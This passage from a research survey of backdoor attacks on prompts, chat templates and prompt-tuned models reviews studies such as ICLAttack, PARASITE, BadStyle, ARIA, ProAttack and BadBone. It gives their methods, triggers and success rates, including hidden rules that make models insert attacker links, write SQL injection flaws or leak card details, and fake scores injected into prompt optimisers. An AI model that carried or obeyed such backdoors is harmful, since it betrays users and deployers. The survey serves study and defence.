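| Summarisation | 27.5–62.5% | 100% |
| School mathematics | 8.5–51.0% | 86.5–94.0% |

The researchers also added the refusal rule to the published instructions of an existing assistant called All-around Writer. The assistant then refused 85% of triggered summarisation requests, and the quality of its other summaries hardly changed.

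Even strong models were sensitive to the layout of the prompt. Moving the word rule from before the worked examples to after them cut GPT-4's ASR on product reviews from 99.5% to 59.5%. With a prompt of 1,084 words, the ASR on SST-2 was still 100% for GPT-4 and 99.3% for Claude 3 Haiku. It was 48.3% for Llama-2-7B and 39.0% for Mistral-7B, no higher than without the rule.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

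An attacker can also leave out the rule and let the model infer it from examples. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) exploit this ability with an attack called ICLAttack. They add the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to some of the negative film reviews among the examples and leave every label correct. Because all the example reviews with this sentence are labeled negative, the model tends to label a new review negative if it contains the sentence too.

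Another version of ICLAttack changes the format (the fixed words around each example) for some of the negative reviews. The attacker puts the user's review in this changed format, and the model labels it negative regardless of its content. The user does not have to type a trigger. However, the attacker must control the software that assembles the prompt and choose the format for each query, and could often use that control to change the answer directly.

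Zhao and colleagues tested 15 open models with between 1.3 billion and 180 billion parameters. These are some of the results on SST-2.

| Model | Clean accuracy, honest examples | Clean accuracy, poisoned examples | ASR, trigger sentence | ASR, altered format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 88.85% | 88.03% | 98.68% | 94.61% |
| OPT-6.7B | 91.16% | 91.27% | 99.78% | 99.89% |
| OPT-30B | 94.45% | 94.07% | 85.15% | 89.77% |
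| OPT-66B | 92.86% | 93.36% | 98.24% | 81.85% |
| Falcon-7B | 82.87% | 84.57% | 96.15% | 99.34% |
| Falcon-40B | 89.46% | 89.35% | 93.51% | 92.74% |
| Falcon-180B | 92.97% | 94.51% | 86.58% | 80.76% |

Attack success broadly rose with model size when the backdoor was a written rule, but not when it was planted through examples. In the Falcon family, it fell steadily as size increased, perhaps because larger models rely more on what the review says and less on a coincidence among the examples.

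Zhao and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for unpoisoned examples. This matters little on SST-2, because OPT-6.7B misclassified 8.84% of the sentences when given such examples. Even if it had assigned the target label in every one of these errors, only about 18% of the sentences with the other label could have received the target label without a trigger.

The ASRs of up to 100% on OLID, a dataset of tweets labeled as offensive or not, are much weaker evidence. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 858 tweets, 239 of them outside the target class. A model that gave every tweet the target label would get the other 619 right, for an accuracy of 72.14%. OPT-1.3B has exactly this accuracy with clean examples. If it was labeling every tweet this way, its ASR would be 100% even without a trigger.

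The ASR depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples and the position of the trigger. With more than four poisoned examples, the ASR for the trigger sentence stayed above 90%. The ASR for the altered format started above 80% and approached 100% with more poisoned examples. OPT-6.7B had an ASR of 99.78% when the trigger sentence came at the end of each text, 36.19% at the beginning and 19.80% at a random position. Trigger position had little effect for the soft prompts of Du and colleagues.

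These results may explain why poisoned examples failed in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who left out the written rule and poisoned two of the four examples with the word "cf". On SST-2, the ASR was between 39.5% and 53.0% for all six models, about what would be expected if the trigger had no effect. Two poisoned examples and a one-word trigger, which Zhang's team normally placed at the start of the text, are poor conditions for ICLAttack. The models were also different. Zhang's had all been trained to follow instructions, and may have been influenced more by the clean task description.

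Combining the two methods did not help either. When the prompt contained a written rule and eight examples, poisoning two of the examples cut the ASR for GPT-3.5 from 99.2% to 47.8%. The researchers had expected an increase and do not explain the drop.

*BadChain* (2024) describes a way to make poisoned examples more explicit. The attacker adds a trigger phrase to some of the example questions and a false reasoning step to their worked solutions. In one case, the phrase was "in arcane parlance" and the extra step multiplied the result by 2.1. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about its answers, it usually described the step as a special operation that was linked to the phrase and would not normally apply. These explanations may not accurately reflect how GPT-4 reached its answers, but they usually included the rule that the examples implied.

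### PARASITE: one question as the trigger

In the previous attacks, one trigger affects many inputs. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) instead look for a system prompt that corrupts the answer to one chosen question without corrupting other answers. Their attacker uploads the prompt to a public collection, and the victim activates the backdoor by asking the question.

The prompt *p* should minimise the sum of two losses:

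E over targeted questions [ −log P(y_adv | p, x) ] + E over ordinary questions [ −log P(y_true | p, x) ]

The first term falls as the attacker's answer *y_adv* to the targeted question becomes more likely, and the second falls as correct answers *y_true* to other questions become more likely. The search needs only the model's outputs. First, a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to its failures. The search then tests small changes to single words.

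Pham and Le used separate questions for the search and the test. For each target, the search used 10 paraphrases of the targeted question and 20 ordinary questions. The test used 100 new paraphrases and 1,000 new ordinary questions, so a prompt that worked only on the exact wording of the search questions would have failed.

The main experiments used TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and counted any wrong answer to the targeted question as a successful attack. In one case, DeepSeek-7B said that the Austrian physicist Christian Doppler was German. The table shows F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The attacker wants a high score on ordinary questions and a low one on the targeted question.

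| Model | Ordinary, hand-written prompt | Ordinary, PARASITE | Targeted, hand-written prompt | Targeted, PARASITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.09 | 63.84 | 54.00 | 33.36 |
| Llama-2-13B | 85.00 | 66.77 | 96.50 | 32.66 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52.11 | 43.99 | 100.00 | 28.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.74 | 50.31 | 95.47 | 34.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.22 | 71.44 | 99.28 | 52.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.15 | 61.00 | 99.55 | 69.47 |

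Pham and Le judge the attack by the gap between the two PARASITE scores, which was 30.48 points for Llama-2-7B and 15.84 for DeepSeek-7B. Llama-2-7B was the easier target by that measure, but comparing PARASITE with a hand-written prompt suggests the opposite. Llama-2-7B already did badly on the targeted questions with the hand-written prompt, and PARASITE lowered its score by only 20.6 points, compared with 71.9 for DeepSeek-7B. DeepSeek-7B had the smaller gap because it was worse at ordinary questions to begin with.

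Accuracy on ordinary questions fell much more than with a written rule. Five of the six models lost between 6 and 18 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, Pham and Le put the loss at about 20 points, which fits a comparison with another baseline where the model had scored 70.33. They found that using more ordinary questions in the search did not reduce the loss, and argue that changing a model's belief about one thing also changes its beliefs about related things. That can hardly explain a loss of 18 points across 1,000 varied questions, most of them presumably unrelated to the target. A simpler explanation is that the search produces prompts that are worse than hand-written ones for answering questions in general.

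GPT-4o-mini is the exception. It scored slightly higher on ordinary questions and lost 46.8 points on the targeted ones. However, Pham and Le tested only 10 targeted questions on each commercial model. With the poisoned prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo still did better on targeted questions than on ordinary ones.

A harder goal is to make the model give one particular false answer. Pham and Le tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They ran the search on questions with two answer options, then tested the prompts on questions with four options and on free-form questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, PARASITE raised the score for the attacker's answer from 41.52 to 73.03 with two options, but only from 58.55 to 62.18 with free-form answers. This gain of less than four points over a hand-written prompt is weak evidence that the prompt had changed the model's beliefs, though the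 researchers interpret it that way.

### Writing style as the trigger

An unusual writing style may look less suspicious in a message than an out-of-place trigger word. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* presents BadStyle, an attack in which a language model rewrites ordinary text in a chosen style while keeping its meaning. The poisoned system prompt tells the target model to insert a web link into its answer whenever a request is in that style. The prompt also contains three ordinary examples and three in the trigger style.

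The researchers wrote their prompts using a general collection of instructions, then tested them on 200 customer-support tickets, a task the prompts were not designed for. They measured the ASR and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of ordinary tickets that received the link.

| Trigger | Phi-4 ASR | Phi-4 FPR | GPT-3.5 ASR | GPT-3.5 FPR | GPT-4 ASR | GPT-4 FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
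| The word "cf" | 36.5% | 2.5% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Biblical | 31.5% | 0% | 89.5% | 7.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Poetic | 30.5% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 17.0% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Shakespearean | 23.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 88.5% | 0% |
| Informal | 29.5% | 6.0% | 73.0% | 4.5% | 59.5% | 0% |
| Legal | 35.5% | 0.5% | 85.0% | 26.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| Step-by-step | 41.0% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 10.5% | 88.0% | 0% |

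GPT-4 reliably detected most trigger styles and never added the link to an ordinary ticket. GPT-3.5 often inserted the link when the trigger was present, but when the trigger was legal language, it also added the link to more than a quarter of ordinary tickets, which a customer would soon notice. Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, usually failed to insert the link.

The poisoned prompts also affected ordinary answers. On GPT-4, the similarity of these answers to reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.406 with an unpoisoned prompt to between 0.350 and 0.392 with the poisoned ones. A customer without reference answers would probably not notice the difference.

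BadStyle also achieved a high ASR in classification. On AG's News, it averaged 96.7% across seven models for biblical style and 98.95% for Shakespearean style. However, there is no figure for prompts without the backdoor on the same rewritten texts, and the rewriting itself may account for part of these scores, as it did in the biblical-style test by Shen and colleagues. The support-ticket results avoid this problem because an assistant without the backdoor would not be expected to insert the attacker's link.

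### Backdoors in chat templates

A written rule asks the model to do two jobs, noticing the trigger and changing its answer. A chat template can take over the first, because it is a small program that runs before the model receives the conversation. Developers often distribute it in the same file as an open model's weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, modify only the template. If *T* is the original template, *m* the conversation, τ the trigger phrase and π the attacker's instruction, the modified template is

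T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ
T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text it would get from the original template, so the backdoor cannot reduce clean accuracy. A soft prompt or a written rule, by contrast, is present in every input and may interfere with the task. When the trigger is present, the model only has to follow an ordinary instruction.

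Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used the original and modified templates, each with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the phrase. The trigger was "please answer precisely", which a user might well type by chance, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, but 14.8% with the modified template and the trigger. Neither the modified template nor the trigger had much effect alone.

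In another experiment, the hidden instruction was for the model to include the attacker's web address. The average success rate was about 90% when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when the model had to encode it. No model produced the address under the other three conditions.

The attack also worked when the researchers tested three of the models in four programs for running open models. Success rates differed from those in the main experiments by less than 5% on average, which is unsurprising because all four programs execute the template that comes with the model.

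Results were more mixed for agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the trigger made agents carry out the attacker's task 60.9% of the time with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B writes out long reasoning before it acts. When the attack failed, the model had usually either considered only the user's task or run out of space before it finished reasoning, so its lower score does not show that it recognised and refused the attack.

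On Agent Security Bench, which has tasks in areas such as finance and health care, GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool in 33.5% of triggered cases, compared with a baseline of 17.2% with the original template. Mistral-8B chose it in 83.0% of triggered cases.

Fogel and colleagues also gave a poisoned Qwen3-14B to an unmodified web-browsing agent and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The backdoor became active when the payment form appeared. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In the other three trials, which never reached the form, it sent nothing.

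### Commercial models of early 2026

Most of the tests of written rules used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models between December 2025 and March 2026. In their attack, ARIA, the attacker gives a general description of the task, the kind of trigger and the desired behaviour. ARIA then uses GPT-4o to write a poisoned instruction and revises it for up to 20 rounds based on the target model's responses.

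The attacks targeted three programming tasks. When the model checked code for security flaws, an oddity such as an unclosed comment made it call the code safe. When it wrote comments for code that used Flask, a toolkit for building websites, it added a link to a fake download page. When it wrote new code, it introduced one of two common flaws, either cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser) or SQL injection (which lets an attacker send commands to a database).

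The table gives ARIA's success rates. The averages for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow from the overall averages and the results for the other two models. The last column gives the average for Zhang and colleagues' word rule, adapted to the same tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Mistral Large 3 | Average of Gemini and Claude | ARIA, all four models | Word rule, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
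| Checking for flaws | 100% | 81.8% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Writing comments | 100% | 85.2% | 96.4% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Adding cross-site scripting | 100% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 88.7% | 86.3% |
| Adding SQL injection | 75.0% | 30.0% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 46.9% |

Chen and colleagues measured the baseline that many earlier studies lack. When the instruction was not poisoned, inputs containing the trigger produced the attacker's result at most 7.5% of the time, so nearly all of the attack's success comes from the poisoned instruction.

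The simple word rule worked about as well as ARIA on three of the four tasks, so two years of progress in language models had evidently not made them less likely to follow such a rule. ARIA's main advantage is that its instructions are harder for auditors to detect. *BadChain*-style poisoned reasoning examples had an average ASR of only 55.5% on flaw checking, which again suggests that a stated rule works better than one the model must infer.

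Each ARIA search took between about 5 and 95 minutes and cost between $0.41 and $23.21 in API fees. In most tasks, the poisoned instructions did better on ordinary inputs than the unpoisoned ones. In flaw checking, average accuracy was 57.6% with ARIA and 46.3% with an unpoisoned instruction. But ARIA had tuned its instructions on 20 ordinary samples, and the unpoisoned instruction had no such tuning, so the comparison does not show that poisoning leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unharmed. The tests were also small. Most success rates for flaw checking are multiples of 1/27, so each test probably used only 27 pieces of code.

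Those tests used Python code. ARIA succeeded far less often on flaw checking in four other languages. Across C++, C, JavaScript and Go combined, it succeeded in 68 of 94 cases for Mistral Large 3, 64 for GPT-5.4, 40 for Gemini 3 Flash and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen and colleagues' claim that the attack generalises well across languages holds for only two of the four models on this task. Claude was an easy target in Python, so its low figure may mean that it applied the rule more narrowly, not that it resisted the attack. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a search on code in the other languages.

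### Readable prompts and trained soft prompts

The attacks need different things from the model, and this affects where each can work.

| Backdoor | What someone who inspects it finds | Use with other models | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained soft prompt | Numbers | Tied to the model it was trained on | React to the trained vectors |
| Written rule | The rule, in words | The same text can run on any chat model | Notice the trigger and obey the rule |
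| Poisoned examples | Correctly labelled examples | The same text can run on any model that learns from examples | Infer a pattern and apply it |
| PARASITE prompt | Readable text, with some misspelled words | Pham and Le ran a separate search for each model | Respond to particular wording |
| Chat template | A few extra lines of code | Needs small changes for each model family | Obey an instruction when the code inserts it |

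Soft prompts do not depend on a model's ability to follow instructions. Du and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT, which could not have followed a written rule, but they needed access to the model's weights and hundreds of poisoned examples. A written rule requires neither and works through any hosted service that lets a provider set the instructions.

A readable prompt helps customers only if they can see it. Buyers of a hosted assistant usually cannot, so a written rule is as opaque to them as a soft prompt. People who download an open model can read its chat template, but few have any reason to. Even a careful reader can miss poisoned examples, because every sentence is plausible and every label is correct.

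Written rules generally worked better on more capable models. Fogel and colleagues found higher success rates among models that were better at following instructions, but did not establish that one caused the other. Exceptions include the Falcon models under ICLAttack and Claude Sonnet 4.6 outside Python. A model that follows legitimate instructions more faithfully still has no obvious way to identify an instruction that serves someone other than the customer.

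## Experiments in which the service is honest but its inputs are poisoned

An honest provider can deliver a compromised system without knowing it. Prompt-tuning services depend on training examples, scores that show which prompts work well, and base models trained by other organisations. Outsiders may be able to tamper with any of these.

Some of the earlier results also apply to an honest provider. PPT trains a prompt in the ordinary way on a mixture of clean and relabelled examples, so a provider who unknowingly received the same mixture would produce the same poisoned prompt. However, the relabelled reviews have an odd word and an obviously wrong label, and a provider who checks the data might notice either.

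### Training data with a prompt wording as the trigger

ProAttack, the attack in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, poisons training data while keeping every label correct and every sentence natural. The attacker picks some training examples that already belong to the target class and attaches one wording of the prompt to them, such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" All the other examples get a different wording with the same meaning. Because the first wording appears only with the target label, a model trained on this data can learn to give that label whenever that wording appears.

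Luu Anh Tuan's group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore developed the attack and first tested it in 2023.

| Task | Poisoned examples | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,000 of 6,920 | 91.61% | 91.68% | 100% |
| OLID | 1,000 of 11,915 | 84.57% | 84.49% | 100% |
| AG's News | 9,000 of 128,000 | 93.85% | 93.55% | 99.54% |

The researchers give no attack success rate (ASR) for a clean model that receives the trigger wording. On SST-2 and AG's News this rate must be low, because the wordings are nearly synonymous and a clean model gets more than 90% of the answers right.

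The attack also worked with 16 examples per class. The next table gives the SST-2 results for different numbers of poisoned examples among the 16 in the target class. Without poisoning, accuracy was 88.08% for BERT-large and 82.87% for GPT-Neo, an open text-generating model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Poisoned examples | BERT-large accuracy | BERT-large ASR | GPT-Neo accuracy | GPT-Neo ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
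| 2 | 88.25% | 12.83% | 76.77% | 52.19% |
| 4 | 81.88% | 41.12% | 75.01% | 84.53% |
| 6 | 83.96% | 84.21% | 75.62% | 96.16% |
| 8 | 81.11% | 96.49% | 70.18% | 95.94% |
| 10 | 80.40% | 99.56% | 76.06% | 99.89% |

Clean accuracy suffered more here than with plentiful data. Correct labels keep the two classes equal in size, but poisoning leaves fewer examples of the target class with the ordinary wording. With ten poisoned examples, only six examples of the target class have that wording, compared with all 16 of the other class. The model may therefore learn to treat the ordinary wording as a sign of the other class. That would explain an extreme result for XLNet, another language model, which had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 53.65% with ten poisoned examples.

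ProAttack is poorly suited to a classifier with a fixed prompt. The backdoor never activates if the provider uses the ordinary wording for every input, and if the provider happens to choose the trigger wording, nearly every input gets the target label and the fault is obvious. The attack makes more sense where users phrase their own requests, since some of them will use the trigger wording by chance and an attacker can use it on purpose.

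NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025) describes such a case from the group's later work. The trigger was an everyday phrase used to ask for a summary of a radiology report. When a request contained the phrase, the poisoned model answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time.

The attacker needs to control a good deal of the data. The poisoned share in the first table is between 7% and 14%, above the 5% limit that most studies of outside contributors observe. Shared datasets could make that control easier to get. In *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, Help Net Security's 2026 report on the later work, first author Zhao Shuai points out that people often adopt public prompt templates and that an attacker could manipulate the prompts in an open dataset.

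### Whether poisoned data also works on a tuned prompt

Luu's group trained all of the model's weights, so ProAttack does not show that correctly labelled data can plant a backdoor in a prompt alone. Their later results suggest that this is harder. Help Net Security reports that ASR fell substantially when the researchers trained only the small set of weights that LoRA adds. ASR rose again when they gave LoRA more parameters to train. The site also reports a similar drop with prompt tuning, which agrees with the weak effect of correctly labelled data on prompt tuning in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*.

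Luu's group proposes LoRA as a defence for this reason, but it protects against only some poisoned data. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports attack success rates of 84.85% to 88.89% for three poisoning attacks on Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also concludes that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors through LoRA. Luu's group designed the defence for attacks with correct labels and says that its effect on attacks with false labels needs more study. PPT's near-perfect scores with false labels suggest that prompt tuning offers little protection against such attacks.

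An honest provider who tunes only a prompt therefore seems fairly safe from the kind of poisoned data ProAttack uses, and can check for the false labels that stronger attacks need. Nobody appears to have tested ProAttack's two prompt wordings with a soft prompt on a recent chat model.

### Feedback that misleads a prompt optimiser

Some developers use a separate language model, the optimiser, to write their application's prompts. The application answers a batch of queries with its current prompt, and people or a scoring model rate the answers. The optimiser then uses the queries, answers and scores to propose a revised prompt, and the cycle repeats with the next batch.

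*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who can influence this cycle but cannot change the optimiser or any model's weights. GPT-4.1 was both the optimiser and the model that answered queries. Optimisation started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and ran for 50 rounds of ten queries each. Most of the experiments managed the revisions with TextGrad, an optimiser that passes written criticism back through a system.

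This study uses ASR differently, to mean the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, that the system fulfils. The attacks use no trigger, so they make a prompt less safe in general and do not plant a backdoor. The gain is the highest ASR after any round minus the ASR at the start.

| Queries and feedback | ASR at start | Highest ASR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, honest helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
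| Harmful queries, honest correctness scores | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Harmful queries, harmfulness scores as feedback | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Harmful queries with fake scores | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Harmful queries with fake scores, honest correctness scores | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 10% harmful queries with fake scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Harmful queries with fake scores, highlighting defence | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

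In the first row, the attacker only submits harmful queries. This backfired because the queries appeared in the first batch, and the optimiser immediately instructed the model to put safety first. In the third row, the attacker controls the scoring service and returns a high score for a harmful answer. The optimiser still treated its changes as improvements in helpfulness, but one of its prompts instructed the model to ignore its internal safety protocols. The gain was 0.45 with Trace, an optimiser that works quite differently from TextGrad.

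Zhao and colleagues conclude that manipulated feedback is much more dangerous than injected queries. But in the second row, injected queries alone produced a gain of 0.18 when the honest score measured correctness. The helpfulness score apparently also measured safety to some extent, which gave the system unplanned protection. A provider's choice of score can therefore matter nearly as much as an attack.

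### Fake scores inside the queries

Few attackers can take over a scoring service, but anyone who uses an application can send it text. In the fake-reward attack, the attacker ends each query with a made-up score formatted like genuine feedback. Queries likely to draw a harmful answer get a 10, and low-risk queries get a 0. The attacker can tell them apart by testing them on the public application. The optimiser receives queries and scores together in one long text, so it treats the fake scores as real and changes the prompt to favour harmful answers. The effect of this prompt injection lasts because the changed prompt is used for all later users.

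The attack raised the gain from −0.02 to 0.23 with helpfulness scores. With correctness scores it raised the gain from 0.18 to 0.48, as much as full control of the scoring service had achieved in the other experiment.

Most of these tests used only harmful queries, whereas a real application would also receive harmless ones. In the more realistic test, 90% of queries came from a mostly harmless collection and the gain was 0.10. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the −0.02 from the first row, but that run used only harmful queries, which had led the optimiser to prioritise safety. A mostly harmless batch is less likely to have that effect. A run with the same mixture and no fake scores would have shown how much of the 0.10 came from the attack.

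The highlighting defence puts a pair of tags around each query so the optimiser can tell where the user's text ends. It cut the gain from 0.23 to 0.07 and raised the average helpfulness score from 0.57 back to 0.61, its level without an attack. Even so, the highest ASR was about twice the starting value. The study describes no attacker who knows about the tags and escapes them by writing a closing tag into the query. Highlighting also can't help when the attacker controls the real scores.

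The experiments did not measure one simple safeguard, which is for someone at the provider to read the optimiser's prompts before using them. The prompts are in plain English, and some of the worst openly tell the model to disregard law, ethics and safety. Anyone who read those would see the problem, but a fully automatic service might have nobody checking.

Feedback can plant true backdoors when developers use it to train a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which poisoning about 1% of the feedback doubled a model's toxicity when trigger words were present. An attacker could try the same with a prompt optimiser, though no experiment appears to have tested this. The attacker would attach fake high scores only to queries that contain a chosen phrase, and the optimiser might then write a rule about that phrase into the prompt, where a reader could find it.

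### BToP's fixed vectors in the base model

Without knowing the customer's labels, Xu and colleagues tie BToP's triggers to fixed points in the model's internal space. They continue the training of RoBERTa-large with this loss:

L = L_P + average over triggers *i* and texts *x* of ‖ h(x ⊕ t_i) − v_i ‖

*L_P* is the usual penalty for failing to guess a hidden word, and including it keeps the model useful. The vector *h* is the model's vector for the blank, *t_i* is one of six rare tokens such as "cf", and *v_i* is the vector the attacker assigned to that token. The second term is the distance between *h* and *v_i*, so training brings *h* close to *v_i* whenever *t_i* is in the text, whatever else the text contains. One training pass through 30,000 ordinary sentences was enough to plant the backdoor.

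Each assigned vector repeats a pattern of four numbers 256 times, such as (1, 1, −1, −1). The six patterns form three pairs of exact opposites. This matters because a model chooses between "great" and "terrible" by comparing the dot products of their stored vectors with *h*, and

log [ P(great) / P(terrible) ] = (E_great − E_terrible) · h

If *h* is *v*, the right-hand side might be 3, which favours "great", and if *h* is −*v*, it is −3, which favours "terrible". A pair of opposite triggers should therefore lead to opposite answers, whatever two label words a customer picks. Real models have extra steps between the vector and the word probabilities, so the symmetry is only approximate. The attacker still has to try the triggers on the finished system to learn which one gives which answer.

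The customers in this experiment retrained the whole model on clean data, usually with 16 examples per class. The backdoor survived because prompt-based training uses the same task as pre-training, guessing a missing word, and so changes the model very little. The attack success rate was between 98.1% and 100% on all six tasks and hardly changed with up to 128 examples per class. The backdoored model's accuracy on fake-review detection was 83.8%, compared with 85.9% for a clean base model.

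Xu and colleagues also searched for triggers in an unmodified RoBERTa, again without knowing the customer's task. They inserted candidate words into Wikipedia text and kept those that most reduced the model's chance of guessing a hidden word. Many of the results, such as "Videos Loading Replay", look like stray web page text left in the training data. More training examples weakened these triggers but not the planted ones.

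Triggers found using RoBERTa also worked on BERT-large, where one set of three-word triggers flipped 57.3% of the model's correct answers on film reviews. But when customers adapted RoBERTa in the conventional way, by adding a new output layer instead of having it fill in a blank, the best triggers found flipped its answers on 12.0% of film reviews, little more than the 10.8% for random words. Prompt-based methods inherit more of the original model's weaknesses because they stay close to it, which is also why they need little training.

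### NOTABLE and UOR

BToP's triggers push the model towards vectors that don't correspond to any particular word, so the final answer depends on the customer's template and label words. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *NOTABLE* that BToP's attack success rate dropped clearly when customers used automatically searched prompts instead of hand-written ones. Their own attack ties triggers to real words that customers are likely to use as labels, such as "Yes" and "Good". They call these words anchors and add others that a classifier picks from the model's vocabulary.

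The attacker trains the base model on reviews of restaurants and other local businesses and on questions about encyclopedia articles, with a trigger in 10% of the texts. Customers then retrain it on clean data for different tasks. The attack success rate exceeded 90% on all six tasks with both BERT and DistilBERT. The method depends on guessing what the labels mean, and Mei and colleagues concentrated on tasks with two labels, where "positive" and "negative" words cover most cases.

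*UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses target vectors, as BToP does, but learns them during training. It treats clean texts and the texts with each trigger as separate groups. The loss pulls the vectors within a group together and pushes the groups apart, so the triggers spread across the model's internal space and are more likely to produce different labels. A second loss term keeps the vectors of clean texts where they were in the original model. A variant called UOR-G also searches for suitable trigger words.

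UOR's score is stricter than BToP's, which required only one trigger to work. For each label, UOR takes the highest attack success rate among the triggers that lead to that label, or zero if none do, and then averages over all labels. If every trigger leads to the same label on a task with two labels, the score cannot exceed 50%.

UOR is also one of the few studies of base-model attacks to include prompt tuning in the strict sense, following the method of Lester and co-authors. The table shows average scores for BERT on 11 tasks. NeuBA, POR-1 and POR-2 are earlier attacks with vectors set by hand.

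| Base model | Customer retrains all weights | Customer tunes only a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 3.91% | 4.51% |
| NeuBA | 22.82% | 17.24% |
| POR-1 | 35.41% | 49.60% |
| POR-2 | 47.97% | 65.64% |
| UOR | 68.77% | 81.10% |
| UOR-G | 83.60% | 81.93% |

For three of the five attacks, tuning only a prompt left the customer considerably worse off, the reverse of the pattern for poisoned training data with correct labels. Training few parameters makes a new backdoor harder to plant, but it also leaves an existing one intact. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) deals with the same problem in LoRA, which can fail to remove a backdoor from a poisoned base model.

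Results varied widely around the averages. On DBPedia, with 14 categories and 15 triggers, UOR reached an ASR of at least 90% on only nine categories after prompt tuning. Accuracy also fell more with prompt tuning than with full retraining. On Yelp reviews with five grades, accuracy was 56.54% with a clean base model, 49.70% with UOR and 52.24% with UOR-G.

### BadBone's combination of prompt and trigger

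BadVisualPrompt, the image attack by Huang's group, puts the backdoor in the trained frame around each picture, so replacing the frame removes it. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) puts the backdoor in the underlying image model instead, so it remains in the finished system even though the customer trains a new frame without interference. The attack is designed so that the trigger does nothing until the model has a trained frame, which means that tests of the model alone should find nothing wrong.

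The attacker has to anticipate a frame that does not exist yet. Yang and colleagues write this as two linked problems, with φ for the frame and θ for the model's weights:

φ* = argmin over φ of L_prompt(θ*, φ), where θ* = argmin over θ of L_poison(θ, φ)

They solve it approximately by alternating between the two. First they keep the model fixed and train a frame on data similar to the customer's, as the customer will later do. Then they keep the frame fixed and train the model with

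L_poison = γ · L_trigger + β · L_clean + α · L_pretrain

The first term rewards the target label on framed pictures that contain the trigger, a small white square in the corner. The second rewards correct answers on framed pictures without the trigger. The third preserves performance on ImageNet, the 1,000-class picture collection on which the model originally trained. Two rounds were enough, and for a small model the whole process took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor.

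The table shows the results for ResNet-50, with the figures for a clean model in brackets. SVHN contains house numbers, and EuroSAT contains satellite pictures of land.

| Task | ASR | Accuracy on the task | Accuracy on ImageNet, without a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.66% (12.44%) | 91.04% (51.58%) | 72.03% (76.15%) |
| SVHN | 99.19% (22.96%) | 93.16% (57.91%) | 71.90% (76.15%) |
| EuroSAT | 96.92% (10.68%) | 95.48% (75.68%) | 72.03% (76.15%) |

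The poisoned model was far better at the customer's task than the clean one, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A customer comparing several base models would probably choose it. The only visible drawback is a loss of about four points of accuracy on ImageNet, which a customer could detect by checking the model against its published accuracy.

The evidence that the trigger does nothing by itself is weaker. On ImageNet pictures without a frame, the poisoned model gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of triggered images, the same as a clean model and about the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* repeats this figure as a main finding. But in the same test, the clean and poisoned versions of ResNet-50 reportedly both misclassified exactly 24.16% of the triggered pictures.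 According to the main results, the poisoned version misclassifies about 28% of ImageNet pictures without a trigger. Unless the white square makes pictures easier to recognise, one set of results must be wrong, and the clean model's figures may have been reported twice by mistake.

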